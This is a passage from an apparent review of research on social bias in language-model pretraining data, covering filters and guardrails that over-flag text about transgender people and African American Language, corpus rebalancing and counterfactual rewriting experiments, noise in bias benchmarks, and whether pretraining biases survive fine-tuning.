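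### Transgender people and the two annotators

The list of people with Wikidata entries says little about groups that a text mentions without naming anyone. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, therefore added searches for words that state a gender identity or nationality. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check users' prompts and an assistant's answers while the assistant is in use. One of the filters, HateBERT, learned from posts in Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged:

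| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail from Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail from Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The blocklist, which consists mainly of sexual words, flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones. All three guardrails had a similar gap, so text about transgender people may be filtered out before training and blocked again when somebody uses the model. The other three filters had no such gap, and Hatebase flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often. The blocklist also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women, compared with 47.3% of mentions of men.

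According to the paper, the researchers calculated these rates only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates don't mean that the blocklist would remove three quarters of all text about transgender people. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each group, and at least one filter flags 100 of those about transgender people and 300 of those about cisgender people. At the table's rates of 76.8% and 48.5%, the blocklist would remove about 77 sentences about transgender people and 146 about cisgender people, so the cisgender group would lose more text despite its lower rate. To compare actual losses, the researchers would have to divide the number of sentences removed for each group by the number of all sentences that mention that group.

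If every sentence triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates must add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions. Either the cisgender figures include sentences that no filter flagged, or the filters ran with different settings at different stages. Either problem would affect the comparison. The two sets of sentences may also differ in kind, because writers rarely mention that someone is cisgender.

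The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Hatebase flagged 0.2%. The two high rates also call for caution, because they could arise if most of the sentences came from one type of page, such as sexual advertisements. In that case, they would reveal little about how the filters treat other writing about Guatemala or Honduras.

Stranisci and colleagues also tested whether people would make the same decisions. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged describes how doctors examine warts. The students most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information, and next most often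 because it had value as a political viewpoint.

The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which probably raised the 88.5%. For example, if people would keep 95% of the disputed sentences but only 50% of those that every system flags, they would keep 88% of a sample in which 85% of the sentences are disputed. If only 40% of all flagged sentences were disputed, the true figure would be 68%. To correct for this, the researchers would have to weight each sentence based on its chance of selection. The students also agreed only 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, and the researchers describe the exercise as a first pass. The exercise supports the claim that filters often flag text that a reasonable person would keep, but it does not establish a precise error rate.

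### African American Language

Dialect is the area where filters appear to remove the most. According to Dodge and colleagues, C4's blocklist deleted 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white-aligned English. Deas and colleagues used the same classifier on 12 open collections. Some of the results were:

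| Collection | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The collections draw on different sources, so filters can't explain all of these differences. The two versions of C4 differ only in the blocklist, so they allow a cleaner comparison. The blocklist reduced the number of labelled documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, compared with about 8% for all pages. The most common feature of the dialect before filtering, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), was also far less prominent afterwards.

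Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 documents in each of two varieties, African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. They put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each filter's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Thirteen filters gave higher scores to the White Mainstream English documents. This count reflects only which variety scored higher, so it doesn't show how many documents a developer would lose at a particular threshold.

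A larger doubt is that the filters may have been scoring something other than dialect. The researchers used documents to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 this classifier often mistook lists of search terms for African American Language. If the test documents also included such lists, some filters may have been right to give the African American Language set lower scores, since most developers would want to remove keyword spam. The documents in that set were also shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most classifiers give shorter pages lower scores.

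A second test avoided the classifier's mistakes by using transcripts of real conversations with speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters ranked these transcripts above tweets and hip-hop lyrics. This is mildly encouraging for natural speech, but such transcripts are rare online. A developer who wants more of the dialect would therefore need better sources as well as filters that remove less of it.

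More text in the dialect isn't always better. Annotators judged that about half of the C4 texts with its features probably didn't come from native speakers. They considered 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to write and thought that 25% reinforced stereotypes. Both shares were higher before the blocklist, so it did some of what its users intended. But the annotators agreed hardly more often than chance on what was inappropriate, and no more often than chance on stereotypes, so these two percentages are rough.

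### Text from a country that punishes one side

Developers can also use filters to correct a bias in the web itself. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. The developers blocked websites that the EU or national regulators had banned for spreading Russian propaganda. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics based on the words that documents shared. They deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

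They argue that Russian law has already filtered this text. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Most Russian web text comes from Russia, so what it says on these subjects reflects what people can safely publish, and a model trained on it could represent enforced silence as agreement. A toxicity classifier wouldn't solve this, because propaganda can be polite. A list of banned sites wouldn't be enough either if official wording spreads as widely in Russian as Waight and colleagues found it does in Chinese.

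This is a serious case for filtering, and it applies to other countries that censor the press. But the method is crude because it removes a topic rather than a stance. It would remove articles by exiled Russian journalists along with the propaganda, and if the clinic with the free classes were in Riga and wrote its page in Russian, it could remove that page too. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, such as public discussion in forums. They expect the text in other languages to offer a wider range of views, but a model doesn't necessarily give the same answers in Russian as in Latvian.

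The developers didn't measure whether the filter changed the model's opinions. Training the model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which they say ruled out meaningful comparisons with versions trained differently. They also ran no tests for political bias, partly because no standard test covers the main languages in their study. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

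## Small-model experiments with filtering and rebalancing

Tilde could not afford to train a second version of its model for comparison, and Udagawa and colleagues put off training on their rebalanced corpus because of the cost. Small models are cheap enough that researchers can train a new one from scratch for every change to the text and every control.

### Ways to rebalance a corpus

This example reuses the invented corpus of 20,000 sentences, half about group A and half about group B, in which 15% of the sentences about A and 12% of those about B are negative.

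Downsampling deletes text from the side that has too much of it. To bring A down to 12%, a developer would delete 341 of its 1,500 negative sentences. Udagawa and colleagues downsampled more drastically, cutting every group to 1%.

Weighting keeps every sentence but changes how much it counts in training. Each sentence gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of sentences that would have this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. For A's negative sentences, the weight is 0.5 × 0.135 / 0.075, or 0.90. The full set is:

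| | Sentences | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negative | 1,500 | 0.90 | 1,350 |
| A, other | 8,500 | 1.02 | 8,650 |
| B, negative | 1,200 | 1.13 | 1,350 |
| B, other | 8,800 | 0.98 | 8,650 |

Both groups now have 1,350 negative sentences out of 10,000, or 13.5%. The training program can multiply the model's error on each sentence by the weight, or draw sentences more or less often in proportion to it. One drawback is that B's negative share rises from 12% to 13.5%. Weighting equalises only what the auditor has labelled, so the word "terrorist" can still be more common near A than near B. Errors in the labels also make the weights wrong.

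Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the identity markers swapped. Group A gains copies of group B's 10,000 sentences and B gains copies of A's, so each group has 20,000 sentences, of which 2,700 (13.5%) are negative. This requires no sentiment labels, and it also equalises how often every other word, including "terrorist", appears with each group. But it doubles the text, and some of the copies are sentences that nobody would write.

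The simplest way to swap markers is with a word list, but this handles grammar badly. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so one program turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek". Learned rewriting instead uses a language model trained on examples of swaps written by people. The rewritten text usually replaces the original, so the corpus stays the same size.

### Training a new model for each change

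Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested swapping, learned rewriting and the removal of toxic text, but not weighting or downsampling. They used the corpus of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build good models from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Their model resembles BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Training it takes about 30 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

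Classifiers flagged 3.12% of the corpus's sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. Male terms were twice as common as female ones in the corpus. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic. The three they print include a racial slur and a milder remark about people who don't want to look like morons.

The bias score is the average of scores from two tests. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one pair about a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female/male astrophysicist". StereoSet offers several ways to complete a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft/determined/fish than boys", where "fish" tests whether the model understands the sentence. Each test's score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability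 than its opposite, so a model with no preference scores 50. The ability score is the average of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

The results, compared with a model trained on the original corpus, were:

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies with gendered terms swapped (59% more text) | Clearly lower | Lower at first, then almost equal |
| Duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Same drop as with swapping |
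| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Less reduction than from deleting toxic ones | Same drop as from deleting toxic ones |
| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Learned rewriting of gender and race | Lower than with swapping | Slightly higher |

Trhlik and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of scores, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell exactly how far apart their scores are.

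Duplicating random sentences controls for corpus size. All the models trained for 140,000 steps, which is 20 passes through the original text but only 12 or 13 through a corpus 59% larger. The model trained on swapped text might have seemed less biased only because it saw each original sentence less often or learned less. The duplicated text had the same effect on ability but hardly reduced bias, so neither explanation is enough. The control is imperfect, because swapping adds only sentences that mention men or women, whereas the random sentences could be about anything. Duplicating the gendered sentences unchanged would have been a closer match.

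In the toxicity experiment, deleting harmless sentences also serves as a control, showing that bias didn't fall merely because the corpus shrank. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxicity itself drives bias, but toxic sentences probably also mention women and ethnic groups more often than random harmless ones do. If so, deleting them removes more text about those groups, which could explain part of the effect. The researchers could have checked this by deleting harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

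The rewriting experiment also raises doubts about toxicity as the cause. The researchers told Llama to make each sentence harmless without changing its meaning, and it failed on very few. If offensive language were the problem, this should have worked about as well as deletion, but it helped surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that Llama may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus. A simpler possibility is that Llama preserved each sentence's meaning as instructed, including any biased claim, such as that women can't drive, and removed only the offensive wording.

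For learned rewriting, Trhlik and colleagues used a model from an earlier project. It changed 84.9% of the passages, 79.0% by gender and 5.9% by race. In one passage, where a parent talks about what Catherine will wear, it changed Catherine to Cameron. The researchers think this method beat simple swapping because it produces more varied text and covers more groups. They also suggest that the model tidied up badly written sentences, which would explain the gain in ability. They ran no control for this experiment, such as having the same model rewrite the text without changing anyone's gender or race.

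### The experiment from 2022

Qian, Ross and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, introduced the rewriting model in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022). They paid 524 people to produce 98,583 rewritten passages over five months, then trained the model on those passages. They used it to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, changing one reference to gender, race or age in each stretch of text, and trained new models on the result using 256 GPUs. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that their own version took about 1/800 as many GPU-hours.

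Qian and colleagues did this with 16 gigabytes of text and again with 160. In this table, lower is better for the first four rows, and closer to 50 is better for CrowS-Pairs:

| Test | Original text, 160 GB | Rewritten text, 160 GB | Original text, 16 GB | Rewritten text, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
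| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Word and sentence associations | 60.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

HolisticBias puts different descriptions of people into template sentences and tests whether a model treats two descriptions significantly differently. The fourth row gives the percentage of these association tests with a significant result.

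Most of the scores improved, and the models trained on rewritten text did as well as the originals on six ordinary language tasks. But the gain on HolisticBias for gender fell from 16 points with the smaller corpus to 5 with the 160-gigabyte one. Rewriting may help less as the corpus grows, but the comparison at 160 gigabytes is imperfect because Qian and colleagues used the published RoBERTa model for the original text and trained the other three models themselves.

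Trhlik and colleagues say they closely reproduced these trends. They found less bias and a small gain in ability, but they measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Qian and colleagues didn't use StereoSet, and their CrowS-Pairs results were mixed. The results therefore agree in general direction but don't confirm each other on any particular test.

### Noise and faulty items in the bias tests

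Two models trained on the same text can get different bias scores by chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values, among other things. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, so chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.3 on StereoSet. Scores for single kinds of bias are noisier, and those for physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points between seeds.

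By this standard, several published effects are hard to tell from noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of text. Keeping only the top 10% of documents according to a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. They conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus, but only the first change exceeds 3.4 points, and only slightly. Removing Reddit from a corpus moved the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, while the race scores moved in opposite directions.

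The rise from 53.9 to 57.6 for race in the 2022 experiment is also weak evidence of harm, since the race score uses only part of CrowS-Pairs. Trhlik and colleagues repeated their swapping experiment with four seeds and got similar curves each time, so that result is probably not due to chance. They don't report repeating the toxicity experiments this way.

The small number of items also limits what the scores can show. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used 210 gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs. With that many pairs, a model that chose at random would usually score between 43 and 57. All four gender scores that Qian and colleagues reported for this test are within that range, including those of the models trained on the original text.

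Many of the items are also faulty. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar checked the gender items in both tests against a published list of 22 common faults. One item compares "the most caring person" with "the most hate person", so a model can choose the stereotype only because the alternative is ungrammatical. Another compares women with house burglars, and a third, about a young or old grandfather, is classed as a gender item but concerns age.

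The gender scores of a set of BERT-like models on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.33 that was not significant. StereoSet mostly covers personality, such as whether men are brutes, while CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. The correlation rose to 0.67 after the items were repaired and the kinds of stereotype balanced. The two tests can therefore measure something in common, but the original versions do it badly, and most reported results use those versions.

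### Why a worse model can look fairer

Trhlik and colleagues found that bias correlated with ability at 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Fisher's method gives 95% intervals of 0.38 to 0.96 and 0.41 to 0.91, so the strength of the link is uncertain, but more capable models clearly tend to get higher bias scores.

There are at least two reasons for this. First, a model has to learn a lot about how people write before it can learn their stereotypes, and a model that had learned nothing would choose at random and score about 50. Second, some items contain grammatical errors, such as "the most hate person", and a model with better grammar gets a higher bias score for rejecting the ungrammatical sentence.

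Any damage to a model can therefore make it look fairer, which is why the controls matter. Duplicating random sentences and deleting harmless ones reduced ability as much as the real changes did, but reduced bias less. Damage is even harder to accept as an explanation for the learned rewriting result, because ability went up while bias went down.

### Scores and behaviour in use

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are intrinsic measures, based on the probabilities a model gives to sentences. Extrinsic measures are based on how well or fairly the model does a task, such as sorting job applications. Developers care mostly about extrinsic results, and it's doubtful how much intrinsic scores reveal about them.

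*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether bias in word vectors, measured by how closely words such as "woman" and "family" are associated, predicts bias in tasks that use those vectors. Across several tasks and languages, the two correlated only in very restricted settings, and the correlation was often absent or negative. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words for both measurements. It found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech.

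Later work on language models has also found that the choice of test data matters. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in use, but not after the researchers recalculated it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that CrowS-Pairs tracked bias in guessing people's occupations less well than some other intrinsic measures. By contrast, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a pretrained model's biases can carry over when people give it a task in a prompt. That study used matching measures for both stages.

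The most likely interpretation is that intrinsic scores predict behaviour when both concern the same stereotype in similar sentences, and predict little otherwise. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) considers the field's most worrying problem to be the lack of evidence connecting bias measures to each other or to real harm.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) found that current assistants can strongly associate surnames with social status without favoring those surnames in decisions. Eight models divided 100 points of probability between levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for surnames typical of the elite than for common ones. The models also scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for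 the surname. Gemini showed practically no preference for elite surnames in these scores, and the effects in four other models were also too small to matter.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible. But Gemini's result alone shows that a model can encode a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions in a given task.

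A lower score in the BabyLM experiments means the model prefers certain stereotyped sentences less strongly. It doesn't mean the model would treat applicants more fairly, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that such small models are too weak for the more demanding tests of behaviour.

Qian and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. They trained their models for five tasks, including judging the sentiment of a film review, then changed the people mentioned in each test example and counted how often the answer changed. For the larger corpus, the answer changed in 3.6% of cases for the model pretrained on rewritten text and 4.7% for the model pretrained on the original text. This is modest evidence that the benefit carries over to these tasks. But the same rewriting model produced both the training text and the test changes, so the test favours a model trained on that kind of edit.

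### What swapping cannot fix

Swapping makes some true statements false. For example, Qian and colleagues print a passage about Queen Victoria that their method rewrote to describe King Victor, an unmarried young man who had to live with his mother because of social convention. They accept such errors in a research model and suggest that a later version could leave well-known people unchanged. That would not protect a medical page about pregnancy or an account of who enslaved whom. Their method weakens every association between a group and a subject, including factual ones that a model needs.

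Swapping genders in the training data can also make a model worse at predicting text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that this often happens when already trained models are trained further on swapped data. One reason is that a simple swap changes the gender but not the social setting, which produces sentences unlike real ones.

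The program also changes only the markers it recognises. Qian and colleagues started from a list of 785 terms, plus a program for recognising names. Names are an unreliable guide to race, since someone called Malcolm may be Black or white. The race categories come from the US census, which classes Arabs as white. Swapping a nationality leaves other clues in place. If the program replaces "Pakistani" with "Japanese" in a hostile article that mentions Karachi and rupees, the model can still connect the hostility with Pakistan, and it learns a false association between Japanese people and rupees.

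Swapping words from a list cannot balance a corpus by dialect. A sentence such as "he running late" has no marker to exchange for another group's, because the missing "is" identifies the speaker. A developer would have to rewrite whole sentences in African American Language, and a model that did this might produce more of the unconvincing imitations that Deas and colleagues' annotators found in C4.

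## Larger models, and what later training does to the result

The swapping and rewriting experiments used models tiny by current standards, and most of the bias scores came from models with no post-training. A developer who pays for a cleaner corpus wants to know whether the benefit will persist in a much larger model and after post-training. Larger experiments have tested this for toxic text, hazardous knowledge and the way a corpus portrays AI.

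### Less toxic text, worse detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that they had filtered with a toxicity classifier at several thresholds. They then measured how readily each model produced toxic text and how well it could learn to detect such text from labelled examples. These are the average changes relative to a model trained on all of C4:

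| Removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Detection of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| Documents with words from a blocklist | 79% | −26% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Detection fell by 8% and 10% on two sets of deliberately difficult examples, and by 1% and 2% on the two other test sets.

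Having less training text can't explain the loss, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved detection by 1.8%. That filter also increased toxic output by about 10%, so the effects of quality and toxicity filters may partly cancel out when the two are combined.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Some toxic text in the corpus might help later training if a model needs to recognise such text to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using OLMo models with one billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, and the largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

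Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another one. When toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity may lie close to the direction for something useful, so that suppressing one damages the other. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

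They then tried several ways to make the OLMo models less toxic. Steering, for example, shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. This table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. The ToxiGen prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts covers toxic text more generally.

| Later step | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
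|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, but after each of these steps it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then shrank.

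The steering results look better than they are, because the same strength of steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Under strong steering, its loss (how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the C4 model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, no better than the C4 model's 13.3 at a similar loss. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the researchers had used ToxiGen text to locate toxicity in the activations, which may have helped.

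The result for preference training is harder to dismiss, because the losses were almost equal (2.71 and 2.73). But 4chan text is more informal and conversational than C4 as well as more toxic, and the experiment has no control with the same amount of polite forum posts.

Because the ToxiGen prompts are about demographic groups, the experiment suggests that deleting every insult to a group could make hostility to that group harder to train away. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in small models, but they measured bias before any post-training, and the advantage might shrink or reverse afterwards.

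Prejudiced text is not generally good for a model. Many stereotypes are politely worded, so a toxicity score doesn't detect that a model makes every nurse a woman. Post-training also mainly corrects the faults that developers have thought of. They can easily collect preferences against slurs, but they probably didn't collect any against valuing lives differently by country until somebody noticed models doing this. If a leaning goes unnoticed, a stronger leaning in the base model carries over to the assistant.

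### When the fine-tuning data outweigh the base model

Early evidence suggested that reducing bias in a base model achieves little. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, recognising people's occupations from online biographies and flagging toxic comments. For the biographies, they measured bias as

bias = TPR(she) / TPR(he)

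where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it correctly. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", which is a ratio of about 0.77.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the base model's word representations, subtracted the gender differences from them, or skipped pretraining altogether. These changes had large effects on the base model's bias but much smaller effects on the bias of the finished classifiers. The pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same without pretraining as with it (correlation 0.93). For toxic comments the correlation was 0.64, so pretraining mattered more there.

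The fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining bias. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Yet when the researchers balanced the biographies by gender, the pattern of bias hardly changed. Removing identity terms from the toxic comments appeared to reduce bias only in models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to leave associations that simply rebalancing the fine-tuning data can't remove.

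This experiment is weaker evidence about assistants than about classifiers. Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies for the exact task they tested, so the classifier could do it with little help from the base model's associations with surgeons. An assistant gets no such training for most of the questions people ask. Steed and colleagues also changed the network directly and left its pretraining text alone.

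Jin and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had found that some of the reduction in bias carried over to later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks, replaced its final layer, and fine-tuned it again on another task without further correction. The effect lasted better than that of the debiasing Steed and colleagues tried, possibly because Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to be less biased instead of only adjusting word representations.

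### Two base models and two sets of instructions

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and later training by training each of several base models on each of several instruction datasets. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating each combination with three random seeds. Models trained on the same instructions should have similar biases if the instructions determine those biases, while models built on the same base should if pretraining does.

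The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a decision. For example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space.

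They grouped the points by base model or by instructions and calculated how well separated the groups were. For each point, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to points in the same group and b is the average distance to points in the other group. The average is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and around 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped by base model, 0.028 when they grouped by instructions, and 0.014 for random groups.

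Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The order of the scores supports this conclusion, but a score of 0.104 indicates weak separation. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base.

Two design choices also favour pretraining, because they limit how much the instruction data could change a model. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

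A larger limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can show that something about the base model persists, but not that the pretraining text is the cause. Only a few of the 32 biases concern social groups (for example, stereotyping and favouring one's own group), and the overall pattern may not hold for those few.

### Gender stereotypes before and after instruction training

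*Bias after Prompting* covers gender stereotypes directly. Its researchers compared base versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with the versions trained to follow instructions. The models read sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun and had to pick the occupation that the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often a model picked it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. This table gives the average size of that gap in percentage points:

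| Sentences | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-trained | Falcon, base | Falcon, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pronoun could refer to either person | 52.3 | 45.7 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Only one reading is possible | 29.6 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 19.2 |

Across occupations, the gaps before and after instruction training correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The instruction-trained models therefore linked almost the same occupations with men and women as their base models did, and the links were only slightly weaker on average.

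Part of the improvement may come from better reading comprehension. On sentences with only one possible reading, Mistral's accuracy rose from 78% to 85% and Falcon's from 73% to 87%, and a model that finds the right answer more often has fewer chances to guess from a stereotype. Ambiguous sentences test the stereotype more directly, and on those the gap shrank by about seven points for Mistral and grew slightly for Falcon.

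The researchers make no claim about cause, and the high correlations don't prove that the assistants inherited their stereotypes from their base models. If nearly all language models link carpenters with men and nurses with women, Mistral's base model would also correlate strongly with Falcon's assistant. A comparison across the two families would show how much of the 0.99 is specific to Mistral. Whatever the source of the stereotypes, instruction training didn't remove them, and none of the prompts the researchers tried reduced bias consistently across models and groups.

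### Associations that do not show in the answers

An assistant can also pass a test of its answers while its activations still link groups with ability. In August 2026, Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such links in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, all after instruction training. They recorded each model's activations for sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences from beginners. Subtracting the average for beginners from the average for experts gives a direction e. The expertise score for a new prompt is

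E = h · e / ‖e‖

where h is the model's activation at the end of the prompt. The score is higher the further the activation lies in the expert direction.

To test whether this direction affects the models' output, the researchers pushed the activations along it. The models wrote more complex answers when pushed towards "expert". In a hiring task with 111 résumés, pushing the other way cut the share of candidates Llama would hire from 95% to 41%.

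Fuentes and Mueller then asked work-related questions in which the user mentioned being, for example, a woman, Hispanic or on a low income. Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but mostly not with race or gender. They conclude that behavioural tests underestimate a model's demographic associations.

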